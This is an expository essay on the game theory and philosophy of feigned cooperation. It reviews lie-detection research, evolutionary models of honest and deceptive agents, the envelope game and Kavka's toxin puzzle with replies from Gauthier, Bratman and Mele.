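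Sometimes the presenter asked a contestant whether he would share. All but one said yes, but only 26 per cent of those who said yes shared. Here the observers did notice a difference between honest contestants and liars. Their estimates rose from 43 to 53 per cent for contestants who were telling the truth and fell from 56 to 52 per cent for those who were lying. Belot's team suggested that a surprise question makes a lie harder to disguise, but only 35 of the estimates concerned truthful answers, so the finding needs repeating.

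### How well people detect lies

A feigner lies about his intentions, so the much larger body of research on lies in general is also relevant. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They correctly identified 61 per cent of true statements and 47 per cent of lies.

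Bond and DePaulo also found that people detected lies better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker, and that speakers seemed more deceptive when they had a strong motive to be believed. The second finding casts some doubt on Gauthier's hope that honest people would learn to make their honesty easy to recognise.

Belot and colleagues pointed out that in many of these studies the experimenter tells the speaker to lie, so the speaker has less to feel guilty about and may be harder to catch. The quiz contestants chose for themselves, but observers were hardly better at judging them.

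### Whether cooperation pays at these error rates

We can apply Gauthier's condition on p and q if we assume that a cooperator cooperates exactly when she expects her partner to, and that two cooperators judge each other independently. Then p, which applies when two cooperators meet, is the square of the share of cooperators whom people trust, and q, which applies when a cooperator meets a cheat, is the share of cheats whom people trust.

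| Error rates from | Trust in cooperators | Trust in cheats | p/q | p/q needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's students, 74% cooperators | 89% | 60% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Pooled experiments, in a half-and-half town | 80% | 65% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Lie detection, in a half-and-half town | 61% | 53% | 0.7 | 3.0 |

Cooperation is not advantageous in any of the three cases. With the error rates of Frank's students, a constrained maximizer would earn an average of $1.43 a game, compared with $1.88 for a straightforward maximizer. With the lie-detection rates, a cooperator would get 0.307 per meeting, less than the 0.333 she would get if nobody cooperated.

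The 80 per cent in the second row is only an illustration, but the argument would still fail with a different figure. With an odds ratio of 2.19, p/q cannot rise above about 1.01, however cautious or trusting people are. On these payoffs, honesty would need an odds ratio of about 11 to break even in a half-and-half town.

Higher rewards for cooperation could make up for poor detection. If Frank's students had made the same errors in a game that paid $2.77 each for mutual cooperation instead of $2, a cooperator would have earned about as much as a cheat. So Gauthier's argument may still hold for bargains in which cheating yields only slightly more than keeping the agreement, provided that most people are already honest.

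The experiments mostly concern people who have known each other for half an hour at most. Pretence may fail more often between people who know each other well. Brosig had a few pairs who already knew each other, and they predicted each other perfectly. But in the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues, players who knew each other were right 70 per cent of the time, no better than chance in that group. Both samples were too small to show whether knowing someone well helps.

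A striking number of people also cooperated. Players cooperated in three-quarters of the choices in Frank's experiment and two-thirds of those in Manson's, although they would play the games only once and would have earned more by defecting. These people were trustworthy, but their ability to recognise one another does not explain how being trustworthy could have benefited them.

### Cooperating without looking

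Even if a face reveals little, people may learn something from how a person decides. When someone asks two colleagues to proofread a paper, one may agree at once while the other first asks how many pages it has. Both may help, but Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) observe in *Cooperate without looking* that we tend to trust the first one more. They built a model, the envelope game, to explain why this is sensible.

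The game has two players who may meet many times. Each round goes as follows:

1. Chance puts a note in an envelope that states how much the first player would gain by defecting this time. The temptation is usually low, with probability k, and occasionally high.
2. The first player decides whether to open the envelope.
3. He cooperates or defects. If he cooperates, he gets a and the second player gets b. If he defects, he gets cL when the temptation is low and cH when it is high, both of which are more than a, and the second player suffers a loss, d.
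4. The second player, who has seen whether he looked and what he did, ends the relationship or continues it. If she continues, there is another round with probability w.

Defection harms her enough that she would be better off without a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low (kb + (1 − k)d < 0).

Suppose that she leaves as soon as he looks. If he never looks and always cooperates, he can expect 1/(1 − w) rounds and earns a in each. If he looks, he loses her anyway, so he may as well defect, whatever the note says. Not looking is therefore his best policy if

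a/(1 − w) ≥ k·cL + (1 − k)·cH

The right-hand side is the average temptation. Now suppose instead that she lets him look and leaves only if he defects. He will then cooperate every time only if the relationship is worth more to him than the highest temptation:

a/(1 − w) ≥ cH

This is much harder to satisfy. Suppose a = 1, w = 0.8, cL = 2 and cH = 12, and the temptation is low nine times in ten. The relationship is worth 5 to the first player, more than the average temptation of 3, so he does well never to look. But if he could look without losing the second player, he would cooperate until the 12 turned up and then take it, earning 7.5 on average. If she gains 1 each time he cooperates and loses 10 when he defects, she would lose about 0.36 on average over the relationship, whereas she would gain 5 with a partner who never looks.

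She therefore has a reason to distrust him for looking, even if he then cooperates, because his cooperation shows only that this envelope held a small temptation. But looking does her no harm in itself, and leaving means giving up a partner who has just treated her well. Hoffman and colleagues show that she still does better by taking looking into account if there is even a small chance that the first player looks. They also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Not looking became established in many of these populations, while in others everybody ended up defecting, which is always a possible outcome of this game.

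In the model, calculation is not always a reason for suspicion. A partner who looks at the temptation will still cooperate if even the highest temptation is worth less than the relationship, and the second player can put up with defection if it does little damage.

The partner who never looks stays reliable because he doesn't know about the 12, which he would take if he did. Gauthier's constrained maximizer, by contrast, may know exactly what she would gain by breaking her word and still keep it. The model thus shows how ignorance can substitute for commitment, but leaves open whether a rational agent who had looked in the envelope could still keep her word.

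It also shows why someone who keeps the option of backing out can lose a bargain even if he intends no harm. A farmer who promises to help but will decide in the morning is planning to open the envelope and see how much he would gain by staying in bed. He may well turn up most mornings, but his neighbour loses the harvest on the mornings when staying away suits him best. If that loss is large enough, she does better to refuse him from the start. A farmer who will come unless the river floods can check the river without arousing the same suspicion, because he doesn't learn from it how much he would gain by staying away.

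### Whether people reward the absence of calculation

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments. In one, participants could check exactly how much helping someone would cost them before deciding whether to help. In the other, the researchers timed how long participants considered the cost. Another person then decided how much money to entrust to each participant, who chose how much to return. Participants who helped without checking, or who decided quickly to help, were trusted more and deserved it, because they returned more.

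In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the first of these experiments on a larger scale, with a planned sample of 1,306 pairs, and announced their hypotheses in advance. The first player had 10 pence and could help the victim of a cheat at a cost of between nothing and 10 pence. She could find out the exact cost, which was always 5 pence, or decide without knowing it. The second player could then send her up to 10 pence. The researchers tripled whatever was sent, and the first player chose what share to give back.

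Helpers who had not checked the cost of helping were again more trustworthy, but the evidence that others trusted them more was mixed. In the envelope game, a partner avoids looking only because he would lose the relationship if he looked. If observers do not reliably reward uncalculating people, he has much less reason not to look.

Engeler and Raihani also let people pay to punish the cheat instead of helping the victim. Punishers who had not checked the cost were no more trustworthy than those who had. One reason may be that punishment harms someone, so a quick decision to punish can come from spite as well as principle.

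### Staging the decision not to look

In both of Jordan's experiments, people were less likely to check the cost, or decided faster, when they knew that the other player would see how they decided. So some of those who didn't look when observed would have looked in private. Their choice not to look was still meaningful, because they acted without knowing the cost and might have had to pay all of it.

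Participants could not hide whether they had checked, because the software recorded every check. Hoffman and colleagues also assume in their model that nobody can look secretly. They argue that people who consider how much a favour will demand of them often hesitate, blush, or ask revealing questions. This is plausible when the favour is requested face to face, but much less so when someone has had a week to think, can send an assistant to find out what it involves, or has known all along. For example, a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper may have seen on the office printer that it is four pages long.

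Secret looks can be deterred even if most go unnoticed, though, because the players meet repeatedly. In the example above, a partner who secretly looks in every round does worse than one who never looks if the other player notices about 20 per cent of the looks, far less than the 70 per cent that cooperators needed in single meetings with strangers. Deterrence is harder when a betrayal would bring more. If the high temptation is 20 instead of 12, the other player has to notice more than 40 per cent of the looks.

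## What happens when imitators of cooperators spread

A lone feigner among honest people can do well because hardly anyone is on guard against him. If others copy him, his victims become scarcer and more careful, so his success may not last. In evolutionary models of this process, a type becomes more common whenever it does better than the others. Types may spread through genes or habits that people learn from one another.

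### Frank's mix of honest and dishonest people

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that a reputation for blushing when lying is a great advantage to anyone who needs others' trust, even though a blush can give away a lie and embarrass the liar. Like Gauthier's constrained maximizer, a person known to have a conscience gets into bargains that others miss. Frank developed the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988).

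Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, defend the idea and point out that it can work even among unrelated people who meet only once. The same mechanism can also favour less attractive traits, such as a taste for revenge, since people have a reason not to cheat someone who will retaliate however much it harms him.

Frank's model contains honest people, who never cheat a partner, and dishonest people, who always do. The Japanese economist 鵜野 (2021), in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, worked through it with specific numbers:

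1. Everyone gives off a signal of trustworthiness, such as a tone of voice. Honest people score between 1 and 5 on it, with an average of 3. Dishonest people score between 0 and 4, with an average of 2.
2. Each person decides whether to spend 0.25 on inspecting other people's signals. Those who inspect pair up with someone whose score matches their own.
3. The partners either enter a joint venture that depends on trust or choose a safe arrangement, which pays 2 each and leaves no room for cheating.
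4. In the joint venture, two honest partners earn 3 each and two dishonest partners earn 2 each. If only one is dishonest, he earns 4 and his victim earns 1. Nobody can punish him afterwards.

A score above 4 proves that someone is honest, and a score below 1 proves the opposite. In between, the chance P that a partner is honest depends on the score and on h, the share of honest people in the population:

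P = h·fH / (h·fH + (1 − h)·fD)

Here fH and fD measure how common that score is among honest and dishonest people. An honest person who gives up 0.25 to inspect and then enters the venture can expect 3P + (1 − P) − 0.25. This is more than the safe payoff of 2 only if P is above 0.625.

When almost everyone is dishonest, the 14 per cent of honest people who score above 4 find one another and earn 2.75 each after paying for inspection, while everyone else earns 2. Honest people earn more on average, so they spread. As they do, a middling score becomes better evidence of honesty, and honest people start to accept partners with lower scores, some of whom are cheats.

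Once more than 87.5 per cent of people are honest, nobody inspects, because even those with the best scores do better by saving the 0.25 and taking a partner at random. Every dishonest person then gets into a venture and earns 1 more than an honest person, so dishonesty spreads.

| Share of honest people | An honest person earns | A dishonest person earns |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.11 | 2.00 |
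| 48% | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 57% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 62.5% | 2.23 | 2.26 |
| 90% | 2.80 | 3.80 |

The population settles at about 57 per cent honest, where the two types earn the same. Neither type can drive out the other, because whichever becomes too rare earns more and spreads again. Everyone earns about 2.2, which is only 0.2 more than they would get from the safe arrangement. Without the dishonest minority, everyone would earn 3.

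If inspection were free, the population would settle at about 52 per cent honest, so charging for inspection makes honesty slightly more common. People who have to pay insist on stronger evidence before they enter a venture, which excludes proportionally more dishonest people than honest ones.

The example assumes that honesty is fairly easy to detect. Once the population settles, about 63 per cent of honest people and 24 per cent of dishonest people score high enough to enter a venture. The odds ratio is about 5.5, as high as for the judgements of Frank's students and much higher than the 2.19 in the pooled experiments. With a weaker signal, fewer honest people could set themselves apart.

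### Changing Frank's assumptions

Harris (2018), in *Preferences and Cooperation*, found that honest people may fail to spread when they start out rare, even if inspecting a partner costs almost nothing. In his model, the honest people are reciprocators, who want to cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate with them. The others are materialists, who never want to cooperate. Players have some chance of learning a partner's type for free, and can pay to raise it. Reciprocators value mutual cooperation more than it benefits them materially, so they pay too much to find it.

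For example, suppose that finding a fellow reciprocator brings a material gain of 1 but feels worth 3, and that each inspection uses 0.01 in resources. If one person in 200 is a reciprocator, the average material gain from an inspection is 0.005, but it feels worth 0.015. A reciprocator therefore inspects, and ends up materially worse off than if she had not. Reducing the resources used to 0.001 does not help, because she then makes the same mistake when only one person in 2,000 is like her.

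Harris's result holds when mutual cooperation brings only a modest benefit or the taste for it is strong. If cooperation is very profitable, inspection that takes few resources helps reciprocators to spread. So Frank's claim that a few honest people can get established depends on their putting no more resources into inspection than it is worth to them materially.

The finding that honest and dishonest people can coexist is more robust, since other economists have reached it without relying on signals. Adriani and Sonderegger (2013) started from the observation that people expect others to resemble themselves. Trustworthy people are therefore more optimistic and trade more, while opportunists expect to meet cheats and miss profitable exchanges. The gains from extra trade can offset what trustworthy people lose by not cheating, in which case both types may persist. *The emergence of reciprocally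 beneficial cooperation*, by Beraldo and Sugden, models anonymous players who may refuse to take part, and this option keeps cheating in check. Their model also assumes that cooperating is sometimes more profitable than cheating a cooperator, which is never true in a prisoner's dilemma.

The dishonest people in Frank's model also never get better at looking honest, although they would gain by it. People might get better at detecting dishonesty too, and *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* notes that such a contest could end in a standoff, but need not. Frank had argued that people will invest more in scrutiny the more harm cheats do them. By the same reasoning, cheats will invest more in deception the more they gain from it.

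### When the ability to deceive also evolves

Heller and Mohlin (2015), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, built a model in which people's preferences and their skill at deception evolve together. Each player has preferences, which determine what she tries to achieve, and a level of cognitive skill. Players meet at random and play a game. The model subtracts more from a player's payoff the higher her skill level, and the types with the highest remaining payoffs become more common.

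A player with more skill than her opponent sees his preferences perfectly and can make him believe anything about what she will do. Players of equal skill see each other's preferences, so neither can deceive the other. They then settle on a pair of moves that neither wants to depart from. Heller and Mohlin made deception this powerful to put cooperation at a disadvantage.

They call a population stable if a small group of newcomers with different preferences or skill can't earn more than the people already there. In almost all games, they found, a population can be stable only if everyone plays efficiently, meaning that the players get the most they can between them, and nobody could gain materially by departing from the efficient move while the other player sticks to it. Two people lifting a heavy table that neither can lift alone are an example, since neither gains by letting go. In such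 games nobody has a reason to develop deceptive skill, and a population at the lowest skill level is stable. If the next level takes few enough resources to reach, this is essentially the only stable outcome.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the efficient move is to cooperate, but each player gains by defecting. Heller and Mohlin's result therefore implies that no population playing it is stable. The coin game, in which mutual heads pays $2 each and mutual tails $1 each, shows why:

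- Suppose that everyone shows tails. Newcomers with the same skill arrive who are willing to show heads to one another. They earn $2 together and $1 with everybody else, so they spread.
- Suppose that everyone shows heads. Newcomers with a little more skill arrive, persuade everyone that they will show heads, and show tails. They earn $3 instead of $2, so they spread if the extra skill costs less than $1.

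Different levels of skill can also stay in balance because skill takes resources to develop. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, skilled players beat less skilled ones, but their gains only offset the resources they used to develop their skill, so both can persist.

Much of this depends on the assumption that equally skilled people can read one another. Heller and Mohlin also tried the opposite assumption, under which a population can be stable even if everyone would do better by playing differently. One example is a town where everybody shows tails. Willing cooperators who arrive there can no longer recognise one another, so they can't start cooperating.

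Frank's stable mix thus depends on limits to how well cheats can imitate honest people. If anyone can learn to deceive perfectly with little effort, the mix may not last. But Heller and Mohlin's deceivers are far more skilled than real ones, and their result doesn't show how long a population might stay mostly cooperative before it changes.

### Cooperation without cooperators

Both models explain a population's level of cooperation by the number of cooperators in it. Goodman (2023), in *The problem of opportunity*, asked whether the level of cooperation has to follow the number of cooperators. He simulated a population of 100 individuals who meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gains 0.1, and if both defect, neither gains anything. A defector who exploits a cooperator gains 0.2, and the cooperator loses 0.1. Individuals with higher totals are more likely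 to reproduce, and their offspring usually behave as they did.

In all three of his simulations, cooperators practise strong reciprocity, which means they cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors even when punishing leaves them worse off. Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.1 and the defector's by 0.4.

In the first simulation, everyone knew what everyone else was doing. Cooperation rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent and stayed there, although a tenth of the offspring adopted a new strategy at random. Almost everyone who cooperated was also a cooperator by disposition.

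The second simulation adds mimics, who prefer to defect but try to pass as cooperators. Each individual has a score for mimicry and another for sensitivity, the ability to detect mimics. If a mimic's mimicry score is more than twice his partner's sensitivity score, he tricks the partner into cooperating and defects. Otherwise he cooperates for that meeting and then goes back to being a defector. Over 100,000 generations, the median rate of cooperation was 82 per cent, yet individuals disposed to defect generally outnumbered those disposed to cooperate.

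In the third simulation, some mimics become silent mimics, which can defect unnoticed and so go unpunished. To do this, they need only a mimicry score higher than their partner's sensitivity. They also punish other defectors. Once the first one appeared, silent mimics took over almost the whole population. The median rate of cooperation fell to 60 per cent, so most acts were still cooperative even though hardly anybody was a cooperator by disposition.

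Strong reciprocity therefore removes open free-riding, but many free riders remain and cooperate whenever a partner would catch them cheating. An observer who counted only cooperative acts would greatly overestimate how trustworthy the population is, and would not expect cooperation to fall if detection became less likely.

The high rate of cooperation depends a good deal on Goodman's rule that a mimic always knows whether he can fool his partner. With these payoffs, the punishment is so heavy that a mimic who couldn't tell sharp partners from dull ones would have to succeed more than five times in six to do better than by cooperating. Real cheats misjudge their chances, so punishment would probably remove more of them than it does in the second simulation. It could not remove the silent mimics, because nobody sees them defect.

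Goodman also left out reputation, memory and the freedom to choose partners. He expects some form of hidden defection to survive when these are added, but has not tested this. An earlier simulation by Daniel Nettle and Robin Dunbar gives some reason for doubt. Goodman reports that mimics in that simulation did not overwhelm the population if cooperators used complex signals and had good memories. He accepts that undetected cheating would have been difficult in small groups where everyone knew everyone else, but thinks it became easier as societies grew.

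People sometimes behave better only because somebody is watching. Goodman describes an experiment in which players could share a sum of money with a stranger. Some could also pay a tenth of the sum to leave without the stranger ever learning of the game, and just under half of them did. A purely selfish player would have stayed and kept everything, so those who left seem to have cared about what the stranger would think of them, but not enough to share.

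### Deceivers who believe themselves

A mimic might also avoid detection by being sincere, as in Alexander's theory that people convince others by deceiving themselves. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested something similar in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Goodman, citing later work by Trivers, adds that self-deception may reduce the mental effort of free-riding.

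Critics object that people are poor at spotting lies. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges recognised only 47 per cent of lies, so a conscious liar would gain little by deceiving himself, and acting on false beliefs would harm him. Most of the experiments covered brief meetings between strangers, where the objection is strong. It is weaker for the small groups in which people evolved, where neighbours had years to notice inconsistencies and a lie was harder to keep up.

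A man who deceives himself into believing he is honest also loses the expected gain if that belief leads him to keep a promise he could profit by breaking. To profit, he must break his word and then find an excuse that lets him go on thinking well of himself. This is quite possible, since, as Goodman notes, people are good at justifying their own transgressions.

A self-deceived cooperator sincerely intends to cooperate but is wrong about his disposition. Unlike a feigner, he has no plan to defect, and unlike someone who keeps his options open, he thinks he has already decided. His partner loses as much as she would to a liar, and asking about his intentions will not protect her, because he will answer truthfully. She would learn more from what he did the last time keeping a promise went against his interests.

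## Kavka's toxin puzzle: intending what one has no reason to do

Someone who wants others to trust her may conclude that she would profit most by meaning her promises. The arguments so far have mostly assumed that she can then mean them. The philosopher Gregory Kavka doubted that she could. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), he described a person who stands to gain a million dollars just by sincerely intending to do something, but who seems unable to form that intention.

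### The billionaire's offer

An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but would not endanger your life or have any lasting effects. If at midnight you really intend to drink it the following afternoon, he will pay you a million dollars in the morning. A brain scanner, which you are certain is accurate, will check whether you have the intention. You need not actually drink the toxin, because the contract leaves you free to change your mind once you have the money.

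The contract also rules out some tricks. You may not give yourself a separate incentive to drink, such as an agreement to hand everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't. Such a penalty would give you an ordinary reason to drink, and there would be no puzzle. You also may not get a hypnotist to implant the intention, or arrange to forget the important facts.

Fear of the pain is not the obstacle. You would happily put up with a day's illness for a million dollars, and if the billionaire were paying for the drinking, you would drink. Kavka's reasoning about the actual offer runs as follows:

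1. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that.
2. You will therefore have no reason to drink it, and a good reason not to, since it will make you ill.
3. You already know this tonight.
4. You cannot intend to do something when you see no reason to do it and a substantial reason against it.
5. So at midnight you will not intend to drink, the scanner will detect this, and you will get nothing.

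Telling yourself all evening that you will drink the toxin doesn't change what you expect to do tomorrow. If an intention were a command that people give themselves, this would work, and you would only need to give the command at midnight.

### Planning to change your mind

Kavka objects to the obvious plan of intending tonight to drink the toxin and then changing your mind in the morning, because anyone with this plan is planning not to drink. At most, she intends to form an intention to drink. Similarly, a man who tells his wife he will be home at six, but has already arranged to be in the pub until nine, does not intend to be home at six, however often he tells himself he will be.

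You could sincerely intend tonight to drink the toxin tomorrow, then wake up rich and see no point in drinking it. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, accepted that a person can form the intention and later not drink, but denied that she can choose the two together. An agent that wants the rewards of sincere commitment and also the option to defect is hoping for this combination. It may get both by luck, or because it does not know itself well, but not by planning.

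Being free to change your mind does not in itself rule out a sincere intention, since the contract allows it and every ordinary promise leaves it open. Gauthier adds that a sincere person may later have good reason to change her mind, for example if circumstances differ from what she expected or her values change. A farmer who will help tomorrow unless the river floods has a real intention, because he will come if it doesn't flood. "I will drink the toxin unless I would rather not" has the same form but expresses no real intention, because you already know tonight that you would rather not.

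Someone who leaves the decision for tomorrow fails the test just as a liar does, because she has not formed the intention. Unlike the liar, she has no plan to hide, but this doesn't help her if the other side can check whether she has the intention instead of relying on signs of a lie.

### Kavka's two conclusions

Kavka concluded first that "our intentions are constrained by our reasons for action", much as evidence constrains our beliefs. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that the Moon is made of cheese, you would have a strong motive to believe it but would still be unable to. In his view, an intention is a disposition to act that is based on something the agent values about the act or its consequences, and a reward for the intention alone doesn't give the agent anything to value in either.

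Kavka also concluded that reasons to intend an act can differ from reasons to do it. Normally they coincide, since people intend to catch a train for the same reason that they catch it. But the billionaire's offer of a million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin and no reason to drink it. We usually judge an intention both by its effects and by the act it leads to, and here the two judgements conflict.

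The conflict also appears in formal models. Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, argued that standard decision theory cannot describe the toxin case, in which the intention itself brings a payoff. When they extended the theory, they found a tension between requiring agents to act as they intend and requiring them to maximize their payoff at every choice.

This is a problem for anyone persuaded by Gauthier's argument that being trustworthy is to one's advantage. His constrained maximizer may receive most of the benefit before she has to do anything in return. If Kavka is right, a person who considers only the future consequences of each act cannot become sincere just because sincerity would benefit her.

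### Sincere threats and bluffs

Kavka had come across the same conflict five years earlier while thinking about nuclear weapons. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) describes a nation whose only reliable protection against a nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out its threat.

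The government can threaten sincerely, intending to retaliate if the enemy attacks, or it can bluff by making the same threat without that intention. Deterrence depends only on what the enemy believes, so a convincing bluff protects the nation equally well, and if the enemy attacks anyway, nobody launches a pointless massacre. This is Sayre-McCord's objection applied to threats. Kavka agreed that bluffing is usually the promising course, but stipulated that this nation fears leaks and spies. He thought bluffs were also likely to fail if the defender lies badly, if the enemy is shrewd and knows the defender well, or if the defender is a group that decides collectively, since its members have to tell one another the real plan.

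If only a sincere threat will do, Kavka argued, three odd things follow:

- It can be right to form the intention to do something that it would be wrong to do. The intention has what he called autonomous effects, which do not depend on anyone's carrying it out, and in this case they prevent a war.
- A rational and morally good person cannot form this intention, because she sees conclusive reasons against the act. A vengeful person can.
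- It may therefore be right for the good person to try to corrupt herself, so that she becomes someone who would retaliate.

She could not do this at will, so she would have to put herself through something like a re-education programme and hope that it changed her values. Kavka compared her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Even if the attempt would probably fail, a small chance of success makes it worthwhile when the disaster is bad enough. She can also bluff while she tries to change, so the option of bluffing is no reason not to try.

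A defender who sincerely intended to retaliate could still hope never to do so, because retaliation would be due only if the threat failed. The toxin case removes this hope, because the intention is to drink the toxin tomorrow whatever else happens. It also replaces the moral reasons against acting with selfish ones, which shows that the difficulty does not come from the defender's conscience.

### Gauthier's answer: drink the toxin

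Gauthier agreed that you cannot intend to do what you believe you will have no good reason to do. But he thought you would have a good reason to drink the toxin, and could therefore win the money.

Gauthier's argument in *Assure and Threaten* starts from a harsher version of Hume's two farmers. The farmer who needs help first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so his reputation no longer matters to him, and he does not care about his neighbour. He is a poor liar, and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. He would do best to sincerely promise to help in return, even if he then has to do it, because otherwise he will harvest alone. But he can promise sincerely only if he believes that he will have sufficient reason to help later. Gauthier proposes that he will, because helping is part of the best course of action he can choose as a whole.

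In the toxin case the possible courses are these:

| Course of action | What you get | Can you choose it tonight? |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink, and drink | $1 million and a day of pain | Yes, according to Gauthier |
| Do not intend to drink, and do not drink | Nothing | Yes |
| Intend to drink, then refuse | $1 million and no pain | No, it can only happen through a change of mind |

On Gauthier's view, drinking the toxin is rational even when the money is already in the bank, because drinking is part of the best course open to you. As Levy (2009) explains in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Gauthier would let you abandon the plan only if you had reason to believe that carrying it out would leave you worse off than never having made it. That condition isn't met here, since a day of pain does not outweigh a million dollars.

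This test gives a different result for threats. Once the enemy has attacked, a nation that retaliates ends up worse off than if it had never made the threat, so it should give up its plan. A government that knew this in advance could not make the threat sincerely. In 1984 Gauthier had defended a simpler principle, which would support retaliation: if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to carry it out when the expected circumstances arise. The philosopher David Lewis rejected this principle in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), where he sided with Kavka.

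Gauthier restricted his argument to cases in which sincerity serves the agent better than deception. It therefore applies to a farmer who accepts that he would be caught lying and wonders whether he is capable of the honesty he needs, but not to a farmer who lies well.

### Can a good plan make a bad act rational?

Levy calls answers like Gauthier's the rationalist solution. He rejects it, but thinks it is arguably the most popular solution among philosophers. He counts McClennen among its supporters, as well as Gilbert Harman, whose 1998 chapter, also called *The Toxin Puzzle*, discusses whether you would have any reason to drink.

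One way to defend drinking the toxin is to treat the intention to drink it as a promise to yourself. Levy replies that such a promise creates at most a practical obligation, since you made it only to get rich and nobody suffers if you break it. Your practical interests now favour avoiding the pain, and the self who made the promise already has what it wanted.

Levy mainly criticizes Gauthier's inference from the rationality of the plan to the rationality of the act. Gauthier calls the plan rational because it leads to a better result than the alternative plan. Levy argues that, by the same standard, we should compare drinking the toxin with not drinking it, and drinking it is then plainly irrational, even if it is part of a rational plan. To avoid this conclusion, Gauthier would have to show that an act is rational because it belongs to a rational plan, and Levy finds no argument for this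 in his work.

That criticism shows a gap in Gauthier's argument, but it doesn't prove that the act must be judged separately. Gauthier judged whole plans because people who judge each act separately end up worse off by their own standards. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality, and the Practical Duties of Agents*, MacIntosh (2022) likewise holds that the correct theory of rationality is the one that would best advance our aims if we obeyed it. He finds problems with the received theory and with both of Gauthier's theories, and offers another that he believes does better by this test.

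Levy would not accept this kind of success as evidence of truth. Gauthier himself wrote that the benefits of believing you have a reason to drink are irrelevant to whether you have one. So the dispute depends on what a standard of rationality is. If it describes reasons that exist whether or not anyone benefits from recognising them, the million dollars only gives you a reason to wish that drinking were rational. If it is a method of making decisions, its results do count in its favour. But tomorrow afternoon you could still ask why you should keep using a method that has already earned you all it can. This is the old problem of whether a cooperative disposition lasts, and calling the disposition rational does not obviously solve it.

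### Bratman on stable intentions

Michael Bratman bases his account of intention on what intentions do for people who have limited time and need to coordinate with others. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he describes intentions as stable, meaning that they rationally resist reconsideration. A person who has arranged to take the 9.15 train does not reopen the question every few minutes. Often she relies on sensible habits instead of deliberating about whether to reconsider.

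Whether such habits could get you the million depends on how closely an intention has to fit what you would later think. Holton (2009), in his lecture notes *Strength of Will*, distinguishes two principles. Under the weak one, you should not form an intention if you believe that you should later reconsider and revise it. Under the strong one, you should not form it if you believe that you would rationally revise it *if* you reconsidered, whether or not you will. The strong principle rules out intending to drink the toxin, while the weak one may permit it for someone who reasonably never reopens settled questions. That exception seems too narrow to help you, though, because habits of not reconsidering are sensible only when they save effort worth saving, and a minute's thought is worth the effort if it avoids a day of pain.

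Bratman added a further requirement, which the MIT OpenCourseWare notes on his view call the no-regret condition. When the plan is over, you must be glad if you stuck to your resolution and regret it if you did not. This separates the toxin from ordinary temptation. Someone who resolves to stop after one glass of wine, and does, is glad the next morning. Someone who drinks the toxin has no such reason to be glad, because drinking it made her ill and she would have had the million dollars anyway. Bratman took this to be the key to the puzzle, as Rudy-Hiller (2019) reports in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, and he discusses the two kinds of case together in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998).

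By this test, the farmer who retires to Florida cannot rationally make a sincere promise, because he would look back on the day in his neighbour's field as a waste. A farmer who would still be fond of his neighbour after the harvest, or proud of keeping his word, could make the same promise and be glad that he kept it.

### The man who could win the money

In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992), Alfred Mele tried to construct someone who could win under even stricter rules, which require the winner to be convinced at midnight that he will have no reason at all to drink.

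Mele's candidate, Ted, is the victim of an evil genius who makes him drink every non-lethal toxin that comes near him, in his sleep if necessary. Ted will therefore drink the billionaire's toxin whatever he intends. He can decide only whether to drink it intentionally, and he does not mind either way. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up, and he would have no reason to give this one up, because doing so would not spare him the pain. So he decides to stir the toxin into a milkshake and drink it, and he goes to bed confident that he will get the million dollars.

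If someone like Ted is possible, Kavka's first conclusion is too general, because some intentions do not rest on any reason for the act. According to Mele, the rest of us fail to form the intention because we are convinced that we will not even try to drink the toxin, and a person cannot intend to do something while convinced that they will not try.

Mele admits that Ted's case is far-fetched, but Kavka pointed out to him that a similar case might arise in nuclear deterrence. Suppose a president is certain that, after a large attack, surviving generals would retaliate whatever orders he gave. He loses nothing by intending to retaliate, and he may deter the enemy by making that intention known. So he can sincerely intend to retaliate even if he sees no reason to do it.

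In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996), Mele criticised Gauthier and McClennen on the connection between rationally forming an intention and rationally carrying it out. Ted's case is already a problem for that connection. It was rational for him to form the intention at midnight, but by the following afternoon he has no reason to drink, and Mele judged that Ted's intention was then neither rational nor irrational. Harman had suggested elsewhere that people are justified in keeping an intention unless they have a special reason to drop it, which would justify Ted in keeping his. The principle helps you less, since a day of avoidable pain looks very much like a special reason.

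### What will move you when the time comes

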